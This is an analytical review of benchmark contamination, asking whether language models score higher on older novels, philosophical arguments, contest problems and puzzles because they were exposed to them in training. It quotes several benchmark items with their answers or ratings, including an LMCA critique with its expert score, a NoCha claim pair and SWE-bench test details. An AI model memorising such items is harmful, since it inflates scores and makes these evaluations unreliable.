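There is less evidence that familiarity makes a text easier to read, and it is mostly indirect. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that models make more subject-verb agreement errors when sentences are complex or contain infrequent examples. If a rare noun can cause grammatical errors, unfamiliar names and technical terms could plausibly make an argument harder for a model to follow.

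Training on some of the Hubble biographies also helped models predict unseen biographies in the same style. But better prediction of a text doesn't necessarily lead to more right answers. On most of the benchmarks, training on some of the questions improved performance on the rest only a little or not at all.

This route would be hard to remove from a test. Even if the builder supplies the text and writes new questions, a model that has read many discussions of free will has an advantage on an old article about it, because it has seen the terms, the usual examples and how such arguments usually proceed. Some of that advantage is real knowledge of the subject, which would also help with a new article on free will. The familiarity gain includes only the part that depends on the particular old article.

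### When exposure does not help

A model can memorise a text without being able to draw conclusions from it. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations into training data in which one speaker had a hidden character sketch, such as a keen dancer who dislikes country music. The sketch never appeared in training, but the conversation gave plenty of clues to it. Models memorised the conversations but did little better than guessing when asked to match a speaker's username to one of ten sketches. In the reverse task, choosing the username that fits a sketch, the best result was 34%, against 10% for guessing, for conversations with 64 copies in the training data.

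These were small models that answered without intermediate reasoning. A current model that reasons in writing before it answers might recall the relevant lines and work from them, so requiring new inference probably protects less against familiarity now than these results suggest.

Memory can also be tied to a particular wording. In another Hubble experiment, models trained on reworded versions of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, still scored at chance on the originals. This is weak evidence, because an 8-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training and no inserted questions scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that received extra training on a reworded test. Their accuracy on the reworded questions minus their accuracy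 on the originals was 9.1 points higher than the same difference for a clean model. The extra training may still have raised their accuracy on both versions.

Exposure sometimes lowers a score. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. In a well-known example of this type, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Wei and colleagues included only one sentence of each pair in the training data. The models did worse on the other sentence than on pairs they had never seen, presumably because they repeated the memorised answer. Accuracy also suffered when the training data contained the multiple-choice form of a question and the test used a fill-in form, falling as the number of copies in the training data rose.

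Outdated facts can also lower a score, as with the basketball coaches in the time-ordered training experiment. But if the benchmark's answer key is equally old, the outdated answer is marked correct and a model that gives the newer one loses the mark. For example, if an old key gives Saturn 62 moons, a model is marked wrong for answering that more than 250 have been confirmed. Similarly, if a published key contains a mistake, a model that has memorised the key scores higher on that question than one that works out the right answer.

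## Do models do better on older books and scholarly arguments?

In the Hubble experiments, the researchers chose how many copies of each question to put in a model's training data, but researchers studying published works can't control how often each work appears there.

Researchers have measured a large advantage for famous older books when a model has to answer from memory. The evidence is much weaker when the model also gets the text, and scores on a benchmark with both classics and new novels showed no clear difference. The main tests of scholarly arguments don't report scores by date, so the claim that models handle older arguments better is still an inference from how training exposure works.

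### Filling in a missing name

The best-known evidence on books is a cloze test that Chang and colleagues gave to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023. For each book, the models had to fill in the missing name in 100 random passages of 40 to 60 tokens, none of which contained any other name. In a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, for example, someone goes to the farm with his family after heavy rain, carrying seed-yams, hoes and machetes. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo". A book's score is the percentage of its 100 names that the model gets right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would score 0.6%.

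GPT-4's average score varied widely between collections:

| Collection | Names restored |
|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy, 1928 or later | 23.5% |
| Horror, 1928 or later | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers, 1924–2020 | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees, 1924–2020 | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK, 1935–2020 | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors, 1928–2018 | 1.7% |

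Of the 22 books with the highest scores, 18 came out before 1923. The exceptions were the first *Harry Potter* book (76%), *1984* (57%), *The Fellowship of the Ring* (51%) and *Fifty Shades of Grey* (49%).

Scores were clearly higher for the old novels than for most of the later collections, but science fiction and fantasy nearly matched them. The comparison also slightly favours the old novels because their text came from Project Gutenberg, while Chang and colleagues scanned the later books from print. A Gutenberg passage is more likely to match the copies on the web exactly, and scanning errors may have lowered the later books' scores by a few points.

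Web presence predicted the scores better than age did. Chang and colleagues took a ten-word string from each of ten passages per book and counted exact matches on Google and Bing and in two corpora, C4 and the Pile. Google returned an average of 2,590 results for strings from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 279 for *Anne of Green Gables*, 3,074 for the first *Harry Potter* book and 41 for *A Game of Thrones*. Among books from before 1928, the rank correlation between a book's matches and its GPT-4 score was 0.74 for Google and 0.84 for the Pile. The books in this group are all old, so the difference between old and new can't explain why GPT-4 scored much higher on some than on others.

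Among later books the correlations were only 0.37 and 0.21, partly because there are fewer copies to count. Many matches for copyrighted books came from Goodreads reviews and from sites with study notes and quizzes. Books taught in schools therefore get extra exposure even while in copyright.

Familiarity also affected GPT-4's wrong answers. When it got a name wrong, the name it gave was more likely to come from a very familiar book than from a barely familiar one. Exposure to famous novels can therefore affect a model's answers about obscure ones.

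### Dating a passage

A model that can fill in missing names from *Emma* won't necessarily do better at a task a scholar cares about. Chang and colleagues tested this with two tasks on 250-word passages, comparing the 10% of books with the highest cloze scores to the 10% with the lowest.

In the first task, the model had to give the year the book was first published. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the best-known tenth of books and 14.5 years for the least-known tenth. ChatGPT's errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years, and it declined to answer more often for lesser-known books. Nobody can date a novel to within a year by its style, so GPT-4 must usually have identified the best-known books and used memorised publication dates. Age may still explain some of the gap, because the best-known books were mostly older and prose from some periods may be easier to date.

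The second task was to estimate how much time passes in the story during a passage. The answer differs for each passage and no reference work lists it, so the model has to read the text. GPT-4's estimates correlated with human ones at 0.50 for the best-known tenth of books and 0.27 for the least-known tenth, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped heavily (0.25 to 0.72 and −0.02 to 0.59). The correlations for the top and bottom fifths were nearly identical, at 0.47 and 0.46, so if familiarity helped at all, it helped only with the most familiar books.

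Familiarity with old books will help a model a lot on a benchmark that asks for facts about them, such as their dates, authors or genres, but it may help very little on one that supplies a passage from such a book and asks about details in that passage.

### Newer models and translated books

Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, extended the cloze test to newer models and ten languages. They chose 20 well-known English novels, half of them in the public domain, that have published translations in Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They also made machine translations into six languages in which they could find no published version, including Yoruba and Tahitian. Besides restoring names, the models had to identify the book and its author from a passage. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best:

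| GPT-4o's task | English original | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the book and author | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| Restore a missing name | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o recognised most of the passages in the new translations, even though no model can have trained on them. Translating an old book therefore doesn't make it a new book for testing purposes. Much of the recognition depended on characters' names, which usually survive translation. Removing the names cut the average recognition rate across all models from 63.8% to 33.6% in English and from 36.5% to 6.7% in the new translations.

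Larger models also restored more names. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 restored 8.5% of the English names, and the 405-billion-parameter version restored 33.1%. These cloze scores aren't comparable with the 2023 ones, because Srivastava and colleagues allowed longer passages and let a character's name appear more than once.

On books published in 2024, the models named the right book and author 0.1% of the time and restored 1.5% of the names, far below their results on older books. This is probably because they had never seen the 2024 books. The result fits a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff. It is not evidence that performance improves steadily with a book's age, which would be hard to test with a set of bestsellers.

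### Reading tests built on new novels

Researchers worried that models had memorised classics, so they built reading tests from new books. *BooookScore* (2023), which evaluates whether summaries of whole books are coherent, used newly published books because an earlier collection of book summaries, BookSum, was already in models' training data. *FABLES* (2024) hired people who had already read one or more of 26 novels from 2023 and 2024 to check 3,158 claims in model-written summaries. Claude 3 Opus produced the most faithful summaries. Using new books reduced the problem of familiarity, but neither project measured how large it is.

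The builders of one earlier benchmark tried to disguise old public novels by replacing the main names. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, given excerpts from these altered novels, recognised the originals and identified the changed names.

NoCha is a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, of which 63 came out in 2023 or 2024 and four are classics. For each pair, a reader of the book wrote a true claim and a false one that differ in a single respect. In an example from the guidelines, the false claim is that Martha marries an art broker despite her romantic ties with Patrick. In the book, she marries before the romance begins. The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and it earns a point only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

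This design blocks several ways familiarity can raise a score. The claims are new, so no answer key is online, and most of the books were too new for much to have been written about them. Pairing each true claim with a false one also exposes models that are right by accident. In one case, a model correctly identified the author's early hints about a murder when judging the true claim, but answered that there were none when judging the false one.

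GPT-4o did best in the 2024 tests, getting 55.8% of pairs right. To estimate human performance, Karpinska and colleagues asked other readers of six of the books to judge 152 single claims, and they agreed with the original label on 97.4%. GPT-4o's accuracy on single claims was 76.7%, so the gap is about 21 points, rather than the 42 points between the human score on single claims and GPT-4o's score on pairs. These models are now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

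Low scores on new novels may reflect the books' length and setting rather than their publication date. Length is a large part of the difficulty. For four collections of short stories, Karpinska and colleagues tested the same claims with the whole collection and with only the relevant story. Claude 3 Opus got 37.7% of claim pairs right with the collection and 63.8% with the story alone. Scores also varied by setting. The main models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction, perhaps because knowledge of the real world helps with the first two. A test with more fantasy among its recent books than among its older ones could therefore show a false effect of date.

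In *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about novels, OpenAI's o1 answered 11.7% of questions correctly without access to the books, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.8%. With access, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 50% and 80%, depending on how they received the text. Direct recall can therefore account for only a small part of those scores, although already knowing a book may still help a model find and interpret the right passage in the text.

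### Classics against new novels

NoCha's four classics allow a direct comparison. Karpinska and colleagues report these shares of correct pairs by publication date:

| Model | Classics | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% (24 of 48) | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 45.7% | 51.2% |
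| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.2% (15 of 48) | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 41.9% | 42.0% |

The two OpenAI models look much better on classics, but all 15 of their classic pairs come from *The Great Gatsby*, the only classic short enough for them to process whole. With so few pairs, GPT-4o's true rate on such claims could plausibly be between about 48% and 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on classics than on new books. The pooled rate for all six models is 42.3% on classics, 45.3% on 2023 books and 45.0% on 2024 books.

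Karpinska and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between pairs and between their writers. The odds of a correct answer were 1.17 times as high for 2023 books as for classics (uncertainty interval 0.64 to 2.15). The comparison found no effect of date, but with only four classics it could easily have missed a familiarity gain of several points. It does suggest that a very large gain is unlikely when a model has the full text and must judge a newly written claim about it.

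The comparison between 2023 and 2024 uses far more pairs and also shows little or no difference overall. Most of the 2024 books were probably published too late to be in the models' training data, while some of the 2023 books may have been included. But even a 2023 novel would have had little time to attract commentary, so this is a weak test of the effect of decades of exposure.

### Moral arguments without their source

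Philosophy should be a good place to find a familiarity gain, because philosophers repeat and dispute well-known arguments for decades. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested models on arguments from three articles in the free online *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model extracted the arguments and rewrote each as premises and a conclusion, and an expert review then removed about a third of them. Some questions gave the premises and asked for the conclusion, and others did the reverse.

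Another language model compared the answers with the reference version and computed an F1 score. This combines precision *P*, the share of the model's claims that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the reference claims that it found:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A model that lists three conclusions, one of them correct, has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.5. Twelve models had average F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51.

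In a follow-up, Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia passage from the questions that asked for a conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by between 0.13 and 0.27, depending on what other help the prompt included. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.544 to 0.679 when the prompt named the theory. The Claude models' scores changed little, with some rising and some falling. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models reconstructed these well-known arguments from what they had learned in training, and that the passage sometimes interfered with their answers.

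Prior knowledge is probably part of the explanation, but the models were also given the premises, which are sometimes enough to reach the conclusion. One example from the paper is the experience machine, an imaginary device that guarantees pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. The premises are that refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure and pain were all that mattered, that refusing is not irrational, and that things like friendship and knowledge have their own value. A careful reader who had never heard of the machine could work out the conclusion that pleasure isn't the only thing of intrinsic value.

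The gains may also come partly from the format. Models lost points by listing extra conclusions, and a long passage gives them more to list. In another follow-up, just telling models how many premises to supply raised the scores of four models by 0.14 to 0.18 on the questions that asked for premises, about as much as removing the passage helped GPT-5.1. A higher score without the passage could therefore mean that the model knew the argument, inferred the conclusion, or gave fewer wrong answers.

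These results don't measure an effect of date, because the three articles cover long-established theories and the study has no recent arguments to compare them with. If the models had known an argument from 2023 equally well, removing its source would have made just as little difference. The encyclopedia is also free online, so the models may have learned the arguments from its articles, regardless of how old the original works are. A test of date would have to repeat the experiment with new arguments of similar difficulty and check whether removing the source lowers performance more than it did for the older ones.

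### Rated arguments

Other researchers test whether models can judge arguments, which is closer to what a scholar does. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects short texts that defend a position, along with critiques of each, on topics including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. Experts can often agree on whether a particular objection is good in these areas, even though people may never agree on the right answer. The experts rated 951 critiques on qualities such as correctness, clarity and how central the issue is, and gave each an overall mark from 0 to 1. A model does well if its marks agree with theirs.

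The 2025 version drew its positions from a wide mix of sources:

| Source of the position | Number |
|---|---|
| Books | 168 |
| Magazines, blogs and online forums | 108 |
| Mostly written by a language model | 68 |
| Volunteers' philosophy coursework | 41 |
| Other datasets | 28 |
| Written by hand for the dataset | 27 |

Models were probably trained on many of the books and forum posts, or on discussion of them. They are much less likely to have been trained on the coursework, and can't have been trained on the hand-written positions before the dataset existed. Comparing scores between these groups would help check whether familiarity makes a difference, but the paper ranks models only on the whole dataset and gives no scores by source or publication date.

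One of its examples shows how familiarity might lower a model's score. The position is a supposed derivation of a moral "ought" from purely factual premises, the first being that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique is that this premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the experts rated the critique between 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 and described the supposed mistake as "a well-known fallacy". Arguments of this kind are often criticized for including an "ought" in their premises, so the model may have rated the critique highly because it resembled objections common in its training data. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues see the error as a typical case of a model reaching a conclusion without much thought, which would also explain it.

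The dataset, now called LMCA, has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an overall score from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. LMCA makes up 60% of that score, and two other tests contribute 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it gives "A and B" a probability no higher than that of "A" alone. DTBench asks multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly about situations where an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do.

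According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall marks and the experts' average. Because experts disagree somewhat, the best achievable score is about 85. If the other two tests have maximum scores of 100, the maximum for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5, the top model in August 2026, scored 73.6.

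The index doesn't report scores by source or date either, but its parts leave different amounts of room for familiarity. The LMCA dataset isn't public, so models are unlikely to have met its ratings in training, although they may know the positions and the usual replies to them. ACCoRD has no answer key to remember, since it compares a model's answers with each other. In DTBench, the vast majority of questions are original, according to Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, where guessing would give 40%. Original questions can thus be easy for a current model, at least in a field with a large literature. (Being original when written also doesn't guarantee that later models never trained on them.)

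A breakdown of LMCA scores by source would be useful but hard to interpret. In the 2025 version, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. If positions from one source had more of either kind of critique, that source's scores would differ for reasons unrelated to exposure.

The groups would also be small. On 255 positions in the 2025 paper, GPT-5's ranking error was 0.080, plus or minus 0.016, compared with 0.173 for random marks. For the 68 coursework and hand-written positions, the uncertainty would be roughly twice as large, even if all of them had enough critiques to compare. A modest gain from familiarity could go undetected.

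The evidence for an advantage on older arguments is therefore indirect, consisting mainly of the replies that build up around a famous argument. A model that has read those replies should benefit most when it has to give the main objection to the argument. It should benefit less when it has to judge an unfamiliar critique of a text it has been given, as in LMCA, and the results on novels suggest that this benefit could be small.

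## Do models do better on older coding, mathematics and puzzle problems?

Models usually score higher on older contest problems and puzzles, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to about 60 points. Models from 2023 and 2024 show the largest gaps, on problems from popular websites. Current models show smaller gaps, but these results are based on few recent problems, and some or all of the difference could be because the newer problems are harder.

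Problems in these fields suit the question because their publication dates are clear. Contest organisers keep each problem secret until the contest begins, then release it to everyone at once, and forums timestamp each post. Grading needs little judgement because a program can check a numerical answer or run submitted code against test cases. Contests also record how well people did, so researchers have a measure of difficulty that they lack for novels and philosophical arguments.

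### Codeforces and Project Euler

Codeforces hosts programming contests, and Project Euler publishes mathematical problems whose answer is usually a single number. In March 2023 Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed up by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 8,116 problems from Codeforces and 837 from Project Euler. Both models had a stated training-data cutoff of September 2021.

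To separate exposure from difficulty, Roberts and colleagues counted how often public code on GitHub mentioned each problem's name or number. They estimated separately, for problems from before and after the cutoff, how the share of tests passed varied with the logarithm of that count and with the problem's difficulty rating.

For Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test were 4.5% higher for each one-unit increase in log mentions. For problems from after the cutoff, the estimate was 0%, with an uncertainty interval from −1.4% to +1.4%. This difference is better evidence of exposure than a drop in scores alone, because harder problems after the cutoff would also lower scores but wouldn't obviously break the link between mentions and success. The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is less clear, because its estimates of 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it have overlapping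 intervals.

The effect on Codeforces is also small. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with a thousand times as many mentions had odds only about 36% higher. On older Project Euler problems, the same difference in mentions would multiply GPT-4's odds by about 15. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. The models had to write a working program for Codeforces, but for Project Euler they gave the answer directly, so a memorised number was enough. Neither model solved any of the 72 Project Euler problems from after the cutoff. People normally write code to find these answers, so a model answering directly would probably fail most of them unless it had memorised the number.

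In the study, mentions on GitHub made no difference to whether a model could give a problem's title from its number, although exposure should make that easier. The problems also changed over time, with the median input in the public test cases rising from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. The regression counts each test case as a separate trial, even though one bug can make a program fail many tests at once, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

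### Sudden drops on LeetCode

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known drops in scores after a training cutoff. It uses 511 programming problems that three contest sites released between May 2023 and May 2024, each labelled with its release date. A model solves a problem if its program passes every test. On problems from LeetCode, one of the three sites, a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved about 60% of those from May 2023 but about 0% of those from September 2023, the month the model was released.

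GPT-4o scores lower on LeetCode problems released from November 2023, its stated cutoff, than on earlier ones. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. The drops begin at different release dates for the two models, which a general rise in problem difficulty wouldn't explain.

GPT-4-Turbo is a useful comparison because its stated cutoff, April 2023, came before all of the problems. If LeetCode had suddenly become much harder that autumn, GPT-4-Turbo's scores should have dropped too, but Jain and colleagues found no drastic change in them. They found none for the Claude 3 models either. Those models had a cutoff of August 2023, so exposure could have raised their scores on the first few months of problems, but apparently not by much.

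DeepSeek's own developers had noticed something similar. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports that both its models and GPT-4-Turbo did better on LeetCode contests from July and August 2023, and warns of possible contamination. But if GPT-4-Turbo's stated cutoff is right, it can't have trained on those contests, so they may just have been easier. Some of DeepSeek's drop could then come from difficulty, though hardly all 60 points. (To allow for later contests being harder, Zhang and Stadie ran their jump tests on LiveCodeBench data with comparison models whose cutoffs fall after every problem.)

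Scores on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, stayed fairly stable for all models. AtCoder supplied 267 of the problems and LeetCode 235, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. The two sites' problems are about equally old, so something other than age must explain why only LeetCode scores dropped. A likely reason is that people post more LeetCode solutions online, but Jain and colleagues didn't measure this.

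The programming language may matter in the same way. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on dated programming tasks in four languages. Its Java score fell from 52.0% on tasks released before the model's cutoff to 32.8% on later ones, and its Scala score fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, stayed low and stable. Harder tasks should have lowered all four scores, so the contrast favours exposure as the explanation. But the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had little room to fall, which weakens this evidence.

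### Mathematics contests a year apart

Difficulty is easier to control for in mathematics contests, because thousands of people sit them each year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school contests, the AIME and the HMMT. When testing began, the 2024 problems had been online for a year and the 2025 problems were new.

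To allow for one year's contest being harder, they matched the two editions using human results. Suppose a contestant who beat 90% of the others scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 contest should then score about 60% on the 2024 one. If it scores 75%, the difference in difficulty does not explain the extra 15 points.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts. Alibaba's open model QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The gap was much smaller on the HMMT, which Balunovic and colleagues think is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

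Training on the problems is only one way to get this result. Balunovic and colleagues note that developers can also use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model or to adjust its settings. A developer who keeps the version with the best AIME 2024 score will tend to get a model that does unusually well on those 30 problems, even if the problems never appeared in training. This also inflates the older score, but not through familiarity with the text.

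The new contests weren't entirely new either. Balunovic and colleagues found close versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online, compared with 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were easy problems that made little difference to the results. Any help they gave models on the 2025 edition would make the measured gap too small.

Chance is a bigger concern because each edition has only 30 problems. For a model that solves about 80% of them, the difference between two editions could be off by about 20 points in either direction. Testing many models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all answered the same 60 problems. If the 2024 edition happened to contain more problems of a kind that suits language models better than people, every model would look contaminated. That explanation is less plausible for a 40-point excess than for a 10-point one.

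This comparison has become much less useful for current models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on the MathArena project, added the 2026 editions of the AIME (30 problems) and the HMMT (33 problems). It reports that the strongest models now solve nearly everything in such contests. GPT-5.5 scored 98% even on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs. When a model can solve 95% of unseen problems, recall can add at most 5 percentage points, which is too small a gain to detect with 30 problems.

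Harder questions leave more room for a gap. MathArena now includes 103 research questions based on papers from January to April 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 74% on research-level questions. Researchers could repeat the AIME comparison at this level with a matched set of questions from older papers, but they would have few human results to control for difficulty.

### Puzzles from before and after 2020

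The most recent comparison by date uses Puzzling-Bench, the collection of community puzzles. They come from a forum where the person who posts a riddle, cipher or logic problem usually knows the answer and marks the reply that gets it right. Sharma and colleagues tested nine models on 255 of the text-only puzzles. They accepted answers that matched the reference exactly and had a language model judge the rest.

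All nine models did worse on puzzles posted in May and June 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier:

| Model | 2020 or earlier | May–June 2026 | Drop (points) | Stated cutoff covers recent puzzles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 | No |
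| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 | No |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 | Yes |

Sharma and colleagues don't call this contamination, partly because there are only 56 recent puzzles. The standard error of each drop is about 8 points, and only the three largest drops are more than twice that. Two of those three are for Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, whose stated cutoffs of June 2026 are late enough that the puzzles meant to be unseen could have been in their training data.

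The average drop was 10.6 points for the six models with earlier cutoffs, which can't have seen the recent puzzles, and 15.4 points for the three with later cutoffs. If exposure were the main cause, the drop should be larger for the first group, so the comparison doesn't support that explanation. Three models are too few to show that models with later cutoffs generally drop more. These three may also have seen very few of the recent puzzles, because a model's effective cutoff can fall months before its stated one.

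Scores didn't decline steadily before the cutoff either. Six of the nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier. The later period has only 36 puzzles, so a modest age gradient could still exist. In a separate run on more puzzles, Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of 749 from 2020 or earlier, 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024, and 47.2% of 36 from 2025. Most of that decline came years before its cutoff, so it looks more like a gradient or a change in difficulty than a sudden drop at the cutoff.

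The weaker models tended to drop further. Sharma and colleagues suggest either that exposure inflates these models' scores on older puzzles or that the newer puzzles are harder in ways that affect them more. The first explanation fits the earlier point that recall helps most when a model would otherwise get the answer wrong. But Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, dropped by only 10 points. It had less room to drop because it scored only 29.6% on the old puzzles.

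In a second experiment, models sometimes had to solve picture puzzles without seeing the picture, which should be easier if they remember the puzzle from training. Without the picture, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5% of the old puzzles and 31.6% of the recent ones, and Opus 5.5 also did better on the recent ones. The recent group has only 20 puzzles, but the result is evidence against widespread recall of the old answers.

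### Interactive programming problems

*InteractBench* has 322 problems in which a program must find hidden information by sending queries. For example, it might have to find a particular zero in a hidden list by querying the sum of the numbers in one section at a time. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 55.4% of the problems on a typical attempt.

The benchmark's contamination check found no sudden drop, but it averaged results over all problems from a given year onward, which can hide one. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems in each of the first five years and 40% in the sixth, with equal numbers of problems each year. As the starting year advances, the average goes from 56.7% to 56%, 55%, 53.3%, 50% and finally 40%. The 20-point drop appears as a steepening decline whose largest step is 10 points.

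A change in difficulty could easily be mistaken for a gain from familiarity. GPT-5.2 solved 74.2% of the easy problems and 34.0% of the hard ones. If the share of hard problems were 20 percentage points higher in recent contests and the share of easy ones 20 points lower, its average would fall by about 8 points even if exposure had no effect. That is as large as several of the drops in Puzzling-Bench.

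### Two faults in SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks often use real bugs from public projects, where the original fix is also public. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks from 12 Python projects. A model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because many tests reject correct solutions and because models have seen some of the tasks in training.

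For the first problem, OpenAI had software engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution might not have, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

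These percentages apply only to the tasks that were difficult for o3. They amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, so a model that failed them all would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Some of the slowdown in progress on the benchmark may therefore have come from bad tests, which are unrelated to publication dates.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the task and its solution, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints that gave too much away. The published examples differ in how much they prove:

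- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a bug in Django, a web framework, from a short piece of the description. The description says that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, so a good programmer could guess most of the fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy.
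- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, described the bug and gave the corrected code with its line numbers. A number alone gives almost nothing to reason from, so this is the clearest evidence that a model had seen the task itself.

All three examples show exposure to the code or the task, but they don't show how much that exposure raised scores. OpenAI gives examples rather than a count of affected tasks, and the benchmark has no recent tasks to compare with the old ones.

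The two faults can also combine. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A model without that knowledge could write a good fix and still fail the tests. If recall explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, though the model may have guessed some of the missing details.

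OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. It later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, mostly because of bad tests or descriptions, so the benchmark has grading problems despite its lower contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

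### How much of the gap is noise?

The table compares results by date. It omits SWE-bench Verified, which has no recent tasks. The uncertainties for LeetCode, AtCoder and the two mathematics contests are rough estimates based on the number of problems, and the uncertainty for puzzles is twice the standard error.

| Field | Models | Gap in favour of older items | Recent items | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
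| Codeforces | GPT-4 | Mentions predict success before the cutoff only | 1,378 | ±1.4% in the odds after the cutoff |
| LeetCode | DeepSeek 33B | About 60 points | About 18 a month | ±23 points |
| AtCoder | All models in LiveCodeBench | Little or none | About 20 a month | ±20 points for each month |
| AIME | Many of more than 50 models | 10–20 points above prediction | 30 | ±20 points |
| HMMT | The same models | Much smaller | 30 | ±20 points |
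| Forum puzzles | Nine models | 6–24 points | 56 | ±16 points |
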